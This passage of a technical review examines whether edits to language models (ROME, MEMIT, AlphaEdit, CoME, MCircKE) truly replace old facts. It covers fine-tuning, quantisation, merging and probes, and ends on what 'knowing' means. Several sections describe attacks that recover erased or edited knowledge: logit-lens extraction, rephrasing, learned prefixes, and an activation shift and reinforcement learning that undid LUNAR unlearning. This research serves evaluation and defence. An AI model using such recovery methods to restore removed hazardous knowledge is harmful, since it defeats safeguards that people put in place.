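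The zsRE scores do not show what the model answered instead. The CounterFact scores are slightly more informative, because an edit fails there only if the old answer is at least as probable as the new one. Unedited Llama 2 gave the "new" answer the higher probability in 20 per cent of cases, much like GPT-2 XL in Meng and colleagues' test. Success should therefore fall to about 20 per cent if fine-tuning made the old answers more probable again, but stay near 50 per cent if the model lost both answers. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, before and after training all the weights on commonsense questions.

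| Model and edit | 100 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100 → 100 | 99.1 → 97.8 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 100 → 100 | 98.9 → 95.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 97 → 97 | 79.2 → 78.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 100 → 19 | 92.9 → 21.9 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 100 → 47 | 87.0 → 48.1 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 100 → 48 | 87.4 → 48.5 |

The AlphaEdit result in GPT-2 XL fits the prediction, since the model again preferred the old answer about as often as before the edit. In Llama 2, success stopped near 50 per cent with both methods and both numbers of edits, which looks more like general damage, though a mixture of surviving and reverted edits could produce the same rate. The figures also need checking, because the GPT-2 XL rate is exactly 21.92 per cent for both 1,000 and 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, and one row of CounterFact results for Llama 2 repeats the zsRE row.

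Even when a model does regain its preference for the old answer over the edited one, the old answer is not necessarily its top prediction. Cheng and colleagues examined cases by hand and found that when an edit was erased, the model often answered with a common word of the same kind. They edited a model to place the employment of the engraver Laurent Cars in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning it answered "London". In another case the old answer, "India", did return, but it also appears in the name of the subject, the television programme "Savdhaan India". They do not report how often each outcome occurred.

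An edit can also fail while the matrix it changed stays the same. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning only the unedited layers lowered CounterFact success from 100 to 60.3 per cent, and fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 57.8 per cent. Training lower layers can change the subject's key, and training higher layers can change how they use the edit's output.

### What replaces the new answer?

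Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the prediction most directly. They edited 50 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and fine-tuned each edited model on web text. They first removed every text containing a content word from the prompt or the true answer, so the model could not relearn the old fact from it. They then tracked whether the model gave the new answer, the old answer, a related word such as another company or country, or something else.

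After ROME edits, the new answer had an average probability above 99 per cent. Fine-tuning quickly lowered that probability, while related words became more probable. The old answer stayed improbable throughout. The model still answered about 80 per cent of comparable unedited facts correctly, so fine-tuning did not destroy such facts in general.

In one example, the edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

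| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After two epochs of fine-tuning | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7%, Google 8% |

After the edit, Microsoft's probability was below 0.1 per cent. It had gone from slightly ahead of Nokia to well behind, so its score had fallen by at least about 1.6 relative to Nokia's. D was therefore negative before the fine-tuning began, and reducing Apple's margin could not be expected to restore Microsoft as the answer. The edit may have lowered Microsoft's score, or raised Nokia's because Nokia resembles Apple. Microsoft's initial lead was also unusually small, too small to meet Wen and Zhang's selection rule.

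The text filter may have put the old answer at a disadvantage, because it removed text about Microsoft from the fine-tuning data but not text about Intel. The unedited facts mostly survived similar filtering, so the filter alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, it could have had a larger effect on an answer that the edit had already weakened.

Wen and Zhang's conclusion that ROME is good at erasing the earlier knowledge is too strong, because the mask of Holmov and colleagues reversed most held-out ROME edits in the same model. Fine-tuning evidently does something other than remove what the edit wrote. It may weaken the part that favours "Apple" while leaving a part that favours technology companies in general, or one that works against "Microsoft".

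### Later edits

Later edits can also weaken an earlier one, but there is little reason to expect them to revive the old answer. Suppose someone makes n ROME edits in the same matrix, with keys k₁ to kₙ and values v₁ to vₙ. From the formula for the edit write, the matrix finally returns, for the key of edit j,

Wₙkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼ(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ), over all i from j + 1 to n

where cᵢⱼ is the strength with which edit i responds to the key of edit j. The value vⱼ is still there in full. The sum adds fragments of the writes for other facts, which favour those facts' new answers. Nothing in it favours the old answer to edit j, unless a later edit happens to insert the same word. The expected failure is interference, not reversion.

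The observations fit this. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) compared the values ROME had stored in LLaMA-2 with those the matrix returned after 200 edits, and found that the values for the first 100 facts had changed greatly. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), a model with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits did fairly well on the last 200 and much worse on the first 200. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a model slowly loses earlier edits, then suddenly collapses and loses its other abilities too.

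In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, kept growing, while the other matrices did not change. Performance on general language tasks declined.

Gupta and colleagues then ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the models. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the hidden states kept their usual size up to the edited layer and became smaller above it. After 2,000 edits, those at layer 40 were roughly half their original size. The hidden states also moved to different regions of the space. They had trained linear classifiers on the unedited model to identify which layer a hidden state came from, and these classifiers began to fail just above the edited layer. A probe for old answers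 trained on the unedited model could fail for the same reason, even if the old answer were still there.

General damage of this kind can occur without any loss of the edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after 1,000 edits. Edit success stayed at 100 per cent throughout.

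Erasing knowledge may have different effects from replacing it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) studied a method that removes knowledge without inserting a new answer, and found that later removals partly restored what earlier ones had erased. This is closer to the predicted return of the old answer, but there was no new answer for it to displace.

### Editing the old answer back in

*On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) reports reversing edits with a second edit that targeted the old answer. After two ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the old answer again scored higher than the new one on 99.9 per cent of the original prompts and 96.1 per cent of the paraphrases. Since the second edit supplies the old answer, its success does not show that any trace of that answer survived the first edit.

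However, a surviving association might make an edit easier to reverse. With MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, the first edit carried over to 80.9 per cent of paraphrases, and the second, which restored the old answer, to 96.2 per cent. But the old answer was still ahead on the other 19 per cent after the first edit, so the second had fewer paraphrases to change. With ROME, the second edit did slightly worse than the first. A fair comparison would use the second edit to set a third answer, such as Denver, and check whether returning to Seattle takes a smaller change to the weights.

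Reversing an edit also does not return the model to its original state. When Caddeo and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, the correct answer stayed ahead for 10.2 per cent of neighbouring subjects after the edit and 99.3 per cent after the reversal. Neighbours share the old answer, so the second edit probably just favoured that answer for nearly every subject. With ROME, four of 1,000 edits, the same four in both models, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so much that the model was useless. In two of the four, the reverse edit made the problem worse.

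### Quantisation, pruning and merging

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a multiple of a fixed step:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits, so going from 8 to 4 makes the step Δ 16 times as large. If an edit changes a weight by much less than Δ, the edited and original weights usually round to the same number. Quantisation could therefore undo an edit and restore the old answer rather than produce a different one.

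Surviving knowledge seems to make unlearning less stable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods that remove knowledge while preserving a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. The method in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) was less fragile and kept most of its effect at 4 bits.

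Lakra and Feng (2026) argue in *CACHE-UK* that rounding can likewise erase a rank-one edit whose changes are smaller than the quantisation step. This is true of most individual weights, but a weight near a rounding boundary can move a whole step. The edit also combines the effects of thousands of weights, so it may survive even when rounding leaves most of them unchanged. Lakra and Feng edited a model that was already quantised, so they did not test whether quantisation reverses an edit.

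Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) compressed edited models in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They made batches of 50 zsRE edits in Llama 3 8B, either before or after compressing it. With MEMIT, edit success was 92 to 93 per cent in either order when they compressed the model with AWQ, a common 4-bit method, and 81 to 84 per cent with GPTQ. These edits survived better than the unlearning did.

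Pruning, which sets weights to zero, did more harm. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues removed a quarter of the weights with a method called Wanda, MEMIT's success rate was 95 per cent in the better order of editing and pruning, and 71 per cent in the worse one. Pruning after editing was generally worse. Accuracy on MMLU was about 59 per cent in both orders, so general damage doesn't explain the gap. But the researchers scored only the new answer, so when an edit was lost, the model could have given the old answer or any other.

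Merging is closer to a direct test of the margin, because averaging an edited model with its original scales down the edit:

θ = θ_base + (1 − α)(θ_edited − θ_base)

At α = 0 the edit is intact, and at α = 1 the original model is restored, including its old answer. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one layer of Qwen2.5-7B on new facts, merged the result with the original model and also dropped the smallest weight changes. Edit success fell from 100.0 to 96.6 per cent for recent facts and from 99.1 to 84.0 per cent for counterfactual ones. The margin account predicts this larger loss, because a counterfactual edit usually has to displace a well-established old answer, while a recent fact may have no strong competing answer. The two sets differ in other ways too, and Fu and colleagues do not report what the model answered when an edit failed.

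### Does a readable old answer predict reversion?

No study seems to have measured, fact by fact, whether a more readable old answer makes an edit more likely to revert. Cheng and colleagues come closest. They compared 20 edits that survived fine-tuning with 20 that did not, and found that the surviving edits had changed the hidden states more. A larger change may mean a larger M, but we can't infer anything about the old answer from it.

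The missing experiment would start with about a thousand edits from relations that have many possible answers. For each edit, researchers would record M and D at the output, and how far the old answer outscores comparable answers in the layers above the edit. They would then fine-tune the edited model on unrelated text in which the old answer and its rivals are equally common, and record whether the model gives the new answer, the old one or a third. Fine-tuning the unedited model on the same text would show which old answers the training alone destroys.

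Among edits with the same M and D, if how easily the old answer can be read from the hidden states predicts whether it returns, then the hidden states contain information about stability that the output does not. If it doesn't help predict this, measuring the output scores would be enough. Scaling the edit down to zero in small steps, as in merging, would be a useful comparison because the old answer has to return by the last step. Facts that revert under scaling but change to a third answer under fine-tuning, as Windows Mobile seems to, would show that the old association can survive an edit without the model returning to it during later fine-tuning.

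## Can an edit also remove the old answer from the hidden states?

ROME and MEMIT lower the old answer's probability only by raising the new one's. An edit could instead aim to remove the old answer from the hidden states so that it can't be recovered. Some methods may do part of this as a side effect. For example, when Guo and colleagues trained only the fact-lookup MLPs, probes found little of an athlete's old sport, although the loss had no term for removing it. Other methods target the old answer deliberately, by penalising it in the intermediate layers or by subtracting a vector that supports it.

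### Penalising the old answer at many layers

Patil and colleagues designed two objectives to defend against their own logit lens attacks. ROME and MEMIT still change the same matrices, but the search for the new value now takes into account what the lens shows at a set of layers L. The Head Projection defence minimises

(1/|L|) Σ max(0, Dˡ(o) − Dˡ₍ₖ₎ + m), over all l in L

where Dˡ(o) is the probability that the lens gives the old answer after layer l, Dˡ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest probability at that layer, and m is a margin. A layer's term reaches zero once the old answer is at least m less probable than the k-th token. The search then has no reason to push "Seattle" down any further.

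The Max-Entropy defence maximises

−(1/|L|) Σₗ Σ_w Dˡ(w) log Dˡ(w)

where w runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable, so this objective makes every word harder to pick out, not just the old answer. Both objectives include the final layer and neither has a term for a new answer, so they delete a fact without replacing it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, one would have to add a term that rewards "Paris".

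The table shows the percentage of old CounterFact answers that each attack found in GPT-J with 20 candidates. The last column gives the accuracy lost on neighbouring facts, in percentage points.

| Edit | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Rephrasing | Loss on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, output "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| ROME, minimise old answer | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
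| ROME, Head Projection defence | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| ROME, Max-Entropy defence | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| MEMIT, output "dummy" | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT, minimise old answer | 39.2 | 46.2 | 34.1 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, Head Projection defence | 19.4 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 3.4 |
| MEMIT, Max-Entropy defence | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 3.3 |

With ROME, the Max-Entropy defence cut the success rate of both lens attacks to about 2 per cent. But rephrased questions still drew out the old answer for 28 per cent of the facts, almost as often as after the plain "dummy" edit. In Llama-2, both defences kept the success rate of the lens attacks below 5 per cent, but rephrasing still worked for more than half the facts.

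This is probably because rephrasing weakens what the edit writes, including any cancellation of the old answer. Patil and colleagues tried to fix this by including paraphrases in the objective, which worked for those exact paraphrases but not for others. A more aggressive edit made rephrasing less successful, but it also lowered accuracy by 27.8 points on neighbouring facts and 4.7 points on random ones.

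The defences worked less well with MEMIT, possibly because MEMIT fits the new values only approximately. A hidden state that meets the lens conditions during the search may therefore no longer meet them after the edit.

### Why the old answer may only be hidden from the lens

If an edit adds a vector d to the last token's hidden state, the lens score of "Seattle" changes by roughly d · u, where u is that word's column in the output matrix. The score of a linear probe that reads the city along another direction, q, changes by d · q. The defences constrain only the change in the lens score. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions, so there are many vectors d that lower the lens score sharply and leave the probe's score unchanged.

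In GPT-2 XL, the defences helped against only one of the two attacks that use the lens. When ROME minimised the old answer's probability, Head Projection found that answer for 35.6 per cent of the facts and Probability Delta for 40.9 per cent. Both defences reduced Head Projection's success rate to 6.3 per cent but left Probability Delta's almost unchanged at 41.4 per cent. With MEMIT, the Max-Entropy defence reduced Head Projection's success rate from 55.6 to 21.9 per cent but raised Probability Delta's from 41.7 to 61.3 per cent.

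Another reason the defences did well on GPT-J is that they covered layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which include every layer the lens attacks read. An attacker who knew about the defence would try layers 10 to 15, or train a probe.

Pushing the old answer too far down the ranking can also reveal it. If the lens ranks Denver, Boston and Portland fairly high but "Seattle" thousands of places lower, that unusually low rank identifies Seattle as the old answer. Head Projection would count this as a successful deletion because it checks only the top of the list.

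*REVS* (2024) applies a similar idea to the weights. It edits individual neurons so that the unwanted token ranks lower when the output matrix decodes them. In GPT-J, it resisted three extraction attacks better than competing methods did. One of those attacks, the logit lens, relies on the same decoding as the edit, so resisting it is weaker evidence of removal than resisting an unrelated probe would be.

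Such tests can be misleading, as they were for a method called LUNAR. Like ROME, LUNAR changes a single MLP matrix. The change redirects questions about the unwanted knowledge to hidden states that produce "I don't know". *Red teaming LLM unlearning* found that LUNAR looked robust in standard tests, including some with access to the model's internals, but that a linear shift of the activations reversed the redirection. Finding that shift didn't require the original weights or knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed. Reinforcement learning also brought the knowledge back, by changing earlier layers so that the computation bypassed the redirection.

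### Changing the circuit that carries the fact

When a model answers a two-hop question, it can still retrieve the old answer through layers that the edit didn't change, so Zhang and colleagues also edited deeper layers. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* introduces MCircKE, a method that first searches for the parts of the model that carry a particular chain of facts and then trains only those parts.

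MCircKE treats the model as a graph. The nodes are MLPs and the matrices inside attention heads, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one contributes to the input of the other. To find the important edges, the method compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. The clean prompt might ask for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen, and the corrupted one asks the same about Lionel Messi. Each edge e then gets a score:

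φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂xₑ, for k from 1 to m

Here xₑ is the signal passing along the edge, x_clean and x_corrupt are its values on the two prompts, and L is the loss. The method averages the gradient over m = 5 points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. A single gradient can be close to zero for a component that is already fully active, and averaging reduces this problem.

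The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores (4,000 edges in the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large). MCircKE then trains small LoRA matrices only for the modules in the circuit. It builds the prompts from the model's original knowledge, so the trained modules should include many that produced the old answer before the edit. But the procedure has no separate step to remove that answer.

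The choice of modules to train affected reasoning. On 1,000 test cases, GPT-2 Large edited with MCircKE answered 67.7 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. Accuracy was 39.3 per cent after training the whole model, 26.0 per cent after training only the MLPs, and 15.1 per cent after training an equally large random set of edges. In the main test with GPT-2 XL, MCircKE scored 49.0 per cent and ROME 12.5 per cent.

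The evidence from hidden states concerns only the new fact. The median lens rank of the new intermediate answer improved from 1,072 to 34, but this does not show that the old intermediate answer is gone, because two words can both score highly in the same hidden state. The old answer could even occupy one of the 33 places above the new one.

The growing difference between the hidden states before and after the edit is equally compatible with suppression. If an edit adds a vector d at right angles to the old hidden state h, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is

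|h| / √(|h|² + |d|²)

When d is as long as h, the similarity falls to 0.71, yet the whole of h is still present in the sum.

It would be more informative to measure how often the model still gives the old answer to multi-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues reported this rate, and it fell with their deeper edits. The published scores for MCircKE count only correct new answers. GPT-2 XL got half of the questions wrong, and many of those wrong answers may be the old ones.

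### Subtracting the old fact during the edit

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, combined editing with unlearning. Their method builds on MEMIT or PMET, which look for a vector δ to add to the hidden state h so that the model gives the new answer. CoME runs the same search a second time with the old answer as the target, which gives a vector δ′. It then corrects the new hidden state z = h + δ:

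z′ = z − α(δ′ − δ″)

Here δ″ is the part of δ′ that lies along the direction halfway between δ and δ′. Jung and colleagues assume that this shared part supports general language ability, so they don't subtract it. They set α to 0.1 and apply the correction only to the 20 per cent of entries where it is largest.

The effect of the correction is easier to see when written another way. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 that point in the directions of δ and δ′. Removing the shared part from δ′ leaves |δ′|(b − a)/2, so before the restriction to 20 per cent of entries,

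z′ = h + δ + (α|δ′|/2)(a − b)

If δ and δ′ are equally long and α is 0.1, this becomes h + 1.05δ − 0.05δ′. Half of what the method presents as unlearning therefore strengthens the push towards "Paris" by 5 per cent, and the other half subtracts 5 per cent of the vector for "Seattle".

The vector δ′ also may not point to where the old fact is. The search starts from a hidden state that already supports "Seattle" and finds a vector that would make this answer even more probable. The existing support may lie along other directions, in which case subtracting a little of δ′ would weaken the answer without removing what the model had stored.

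The gains are consistent with a modest change of this kind. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, adding CoME to MEMIT raised efficacy from 98.9 to 99.4 per cent and generalisation from 88.6 to 91.1 per cent. Adding it to PMET in Llama 3 raised efficacy from 90.5 to 92.4 per cent and generalisation from 79.2 to 83.6 per cent. These scores can improve because the new answer has become more probable or the old one less so.

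Leaving out δ′ should help separate these explanations, but the results conflict. Generalisation fell back to 88.6 per cent in the MEMIT version for GPT-J but rose from 95.3 to 96.6 per cent in the PMET version, although locality there fell from 70.3 to 65.5 per cent.

Jung and colleagues did not examine hidden states or try to extract the old answers. In one of their examples, Llama 3 edited with PMET continued a prompt about the language of the newspaper *El Correo* with both "English" and "Spanish". When edited with CoME, it wrote only "English".

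On held-out facts edited with CoME, the learned prefix of Baser and colleagues restored the unedited model's top prediction in 77 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL, 79 per cent in GPT-J and 84 per cent in Llama 3, almost the same rates as with MEMIT. CoME therefore offers little protection against this kind of recovery. But these results don't show whether CoME removes the old answer from the hidden states when the prompt has no prefix. The prefix greatly weakened what MEMIT's edit writes to the hidden states, and if it does the same with CoME, it also weakens whatever part of the write was cancelling the old answer.

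### Traces in the weights

One can also look for old knowledge in the weights instead of the hidden states. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, did this for whole concepts, such as Harry Potter. They started from the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its second matrix:

Wk = Σⱼ kⱼwⱼ

Here wⱼ is a column, and kⱼ, an entry of the key, determines how strongly that column contributes. Multiplying a column by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word. For one column in layer 20 of Llama 2, the highest-scoring words included Harry, Hog, Row, Ministry and wand.

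Hong and colleagues call such columns concept vectors. They used GPT-4 to help rank the candidates, checked the best by hand, and added random noise to each one. They kept a column only if the noise changed the model's answers about that column's concept much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 concepts in Llama 2 and OLMo, two models with 7 billion parameters each. They then compared each column before and after unlearning, using cosine similarity and the overlap between the two sets of top 200 words.

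Methods based on fine-tuning barely changed the concept vectors, even though the models' answers about the concept changed a great deal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity was 0.999, and the Jaccard similarity of the word lists (their overlap divided by their union) was at least 0.98. The published version, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), still concludes that existing methods mostly suppress knowledge.

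They also tested MEMIT with Patil and colleagues' objectives, editing an average of 47 facts per concept. The Jaccard similarity in Llama 2 was 0.73 with "dummy" as the target and 0.81 with Max-Entropy. A value of 0.73 means the two lists share about 168 of their 200 words. By this measure, Max-Entropy, which was designed to clear the lens readings, changed the stored concept less than the simpler "dummy" objective did in Llama 2, but more in OLMo.

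For edits, this similarity partly follows from how the update is computed. A ROME update changes column j by Λ times the j-th entry of C⁻¹k\*. Llama 2 has 11,008 such columns in each MLP, and small changes to many of them can add up to a completely different output for the edited key. MEMIT's updates work in a similar way. An edit can therefore cancel the old value on its own prompt while leaving a column almost unchanged. The similarity does suggest that the column can still supply the old knowledge on prompts with other keys.

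Hong and colleagues tested the effect of direct damage by adding noise to the concept vector and then training only that column to forget. This reduced the Jaccard similarity to 0.02. They compared the model's answers with its earlier ones using BLEU, a score of word overlap that is 1 for identical texts. Answers about the concept scored 0.46 after this treatment and 0.09 after the "dummy" edits. MEMIT thus changed the answers far more while leaving the column mostly intact, so the model must also draw on other weights.

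Prompts meant to bypass unlearning increased the activation of the concept vectors. After one form of unlearning, the average activation rose from 2.14 to 3.07 with one prompt and to 3.14 with another. But the same prompts increased it about as much in the original model, from 2.50 to 3.34 and 3.58. So the increase does not specifically reverse the unlearning, though it may be enough to make a suppressed concept available again.

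Some of the remaining knowledge is outside the MLPs. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed features related to a concept from the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They also changed the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on a few paragraphs about the concept. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose to only 35 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent. After earlier methods, the same fine-tuning raised it to 70–76 per cent.

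This approach is better suited to removing a whole concept than to changing one fact. The edited model still has to recognise the Space Needle as a tower, and changing the embedding of "le" would affect every other word that contains this token.

### The cost to other facts

Removing an old answer puts neighbouring facts at particular risk because they have the same answer. The keys for other sights in Seattle may resemble the key for the Space Needle, so an edit that cancels "Seattle" for the Space Needle may partly cancel it for them too. In the experiments with ROME on GPT-J, minimising the old answer reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts more than twice as much as writing "dummy" did. The lens defences caused a reduction between those two.

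By comparison, CoME reduced locality on CounterFact only slightly, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, but it also subtracts very little. When Jung and colleagues applied the correction to all entries of the vector instead of the largest 20 per cent, generalisation with MEMIT rose to 94.4 per cent and locality fell from 73.2 to 68.9 per cent. Larger values of α had a similar effect.

MCircKE changed the MMLU score by 0.10 per cent and the score on a test of commonsense questions by 0.24 per cent. These small changes suggest that general ability was preserved, but such tests rarely include questions about facts closely related to the edited one. Deleting whole concepts was much more harmful. After the MEMIT edits in Llama 2, the model's answers to questions about other concepts also changed considerably, with BLEU scores between 0.35 and 0.38.

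### What a test of removal would include

If an edit removed the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, the model should treat the Space Needle like a tower whose city it didn't know before the edit placed it in Paris. An invented tower, also edited to be in Paris, could serve as the control here too. In the layers above the edit, "Seattle" should score the same for both towers, relative to other cities. Researchers should check this at both the last subject token and the last token of the prompt, using at least one probe that wasn't part of the editing objective and that they have retrained on the edited model.

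The test also needs to include attempts to recover the old answer. Deeb and Roger give an attacker some of the removed facts and measure whether other removed facts return that cannot be guessed from the ones given, much as Guo and colleagues did with the athletes. For edits, the attempts should include retraining, new paraphrases and two-hop questions. Multiple-choice questions are useful because a model may select the old answer from a list even if it no longer produces that answer to an open question. After one of the methods that Suslik and colleagues tested, Llama correctly answered 4.8 per cent of open questions about the removed concepts but 36.9 per cent of multiple-choice questions, which is somewhat above chance.

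A rise in multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much knowledge a model has recovered. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems raised accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge for five of six unlearning methods. When the experimenters read the models' responses, only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers looked genuine. The others contained contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

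Finally, comparisons between methods should hold damage to neighbouring facts constant. Otherwise, a method could appear to remove the Space Needle's old location better than other methods do only because it made the model less likely to answer "Seattle" for any landmark.

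## When may one say that an edit changed what a model knows?

An edited model can give the new answer to one question and the old answer to another. Whether the edit changed what the model knows therefore depends on what "know" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### Answering, encoding and guiding

In the simplest sense, a model knows a fact if it correctly answers the question about it. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this definition, and the efficacy score for edits measures the same thing. Others count a fact as known if the model encodes it, even if the model doesn't give it when asked. A more demanding sense requires the fact to guide the model's other answers. For example, someone who knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle will also say that it is in the United States, and won't plan to see it on a trip to Paris.

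An edit can change what a model knows in one of these senses but not in another. After the edit that changed Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, the model answered Hartford when asked directly but still gave Madrid as the capital of Picasso's country, so the old fact apparently still guided that answer. Neither question mentioned either city, so the model must have encoded both, and the edit had added the new answer without removing the old one.

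Strictly speaking, nobody can know something false. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and most of them require the claim to be true. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris can at best believe it is there. Since most editing experiments insert falsehoods, philosophical work on belief is at least as relevant to them as work on knowledge.

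Fierro and colleagues also point out that editing studies usually mix definitions of knowledge. When selecting facts to edit, researchers count a fact as known if the model answers one prompt correctly, but they judge the edit partly on paraphrases, so the new answer has to meet a higher standard than the old one.

An even stricter definition requires that nothing else the model believes contradicts the fact. Llama 3 8B failed this test without any edit. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Demanding perfect consistency of an edited fact would therefore be unfair, and a better standard is that it be as consistent as the same model's unedited facts.

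Experts disagree about whether the word "know" applies to language models. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said that current language models do not know anything and 11 per cent said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31 per cent said that the models do not and 34 per cent said that they do.

### Facts that unedited models encode but cannot recall

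Encoding and answering come apart even in models that nobody has edited. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. The score for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

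where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones.

In the encoding test, the model received the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, then had to continue the text or answer a question about it. The model encodes the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. The knowledge test used four questions without the passage. Two asked for the object, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two asked in reverse which band played its first gig there. The model knows the fact only if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four. The other four questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

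The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11 to 12 per cent when they could reason first. Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the obscure pages and 84.6 per cent of those from the popular ones.

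The definitions produce part of this gap, because a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two questions but knows it only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, which is close to the reported result. But real questions about the same fact are not independent, and a gap remains under a weaker requirement. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded, and on reverse questions 74 per cent.

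The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the missing answers were in the model. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they encoded but had not recalled, and at most 20 per cent of those they did not encode. Answering took only one step, so the models had little to work out.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a similar gap in hidden states, which Calderon and colleagues did not examine. They trained a linear classifier to judge from a model's hidden states whether an answer was correct, then tested it on about 1,700 other questions. On average across three models, the classifier ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 40 per cent more often, in relative terms, than the model's output probabilities did. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though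 the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

A model that stops answering "Seattle" after an edit may still encode the old fact, just as unedited models encode many facts they cannot recall. An edited model is therefore not unusual if the old answer remains in its hidden states.

One could also apply the encoding test to an edited model by giving it an article about the Space Needle that stops just before the first mention of Seattle. But as with other prefixes, if the model gave the old answer, that would not show that the old association is active on the ordinary prompt.

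### From "decodable" to "known"

Claims that an edited model still knows the old fact often rest on an argument like this:

1. A probe or lens can decode "Seattle" from the edited model's hidden states.
2. This is possible only because the model still links the Space Needle to Seattle.
3. A model that still has this link knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

Many experiments support the claim about decoding, at least for some edits. They are weaker evidence that the model itself contains a link, because the prompt or the probe may supply it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give an example from probes that classify statements as true or false. Some of these probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but their accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included negated sentences. The probes had evidently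 learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief, all of which can be met to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate on matters where one expects the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the result stays the same when a sentence is reworded and reverses when the sentence is negated. It should be uniform, meaning that the same decoding method works across subjects. The model should also use the representation to determine its output.

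These requirements concern representations of truth, but the requirement of use also applies to a trace of a particular city, such as "Seattle". If no later layer uses the trace, it does not affect the model's answers, and there is little reason to call it knowledge.

A defender of the argument can reply that people know many things they are not using. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue knows the name, and may recognise it at once in a list. The defender could then say that a model knows a fact if it has a link that could guide its answers under suitable conditions.

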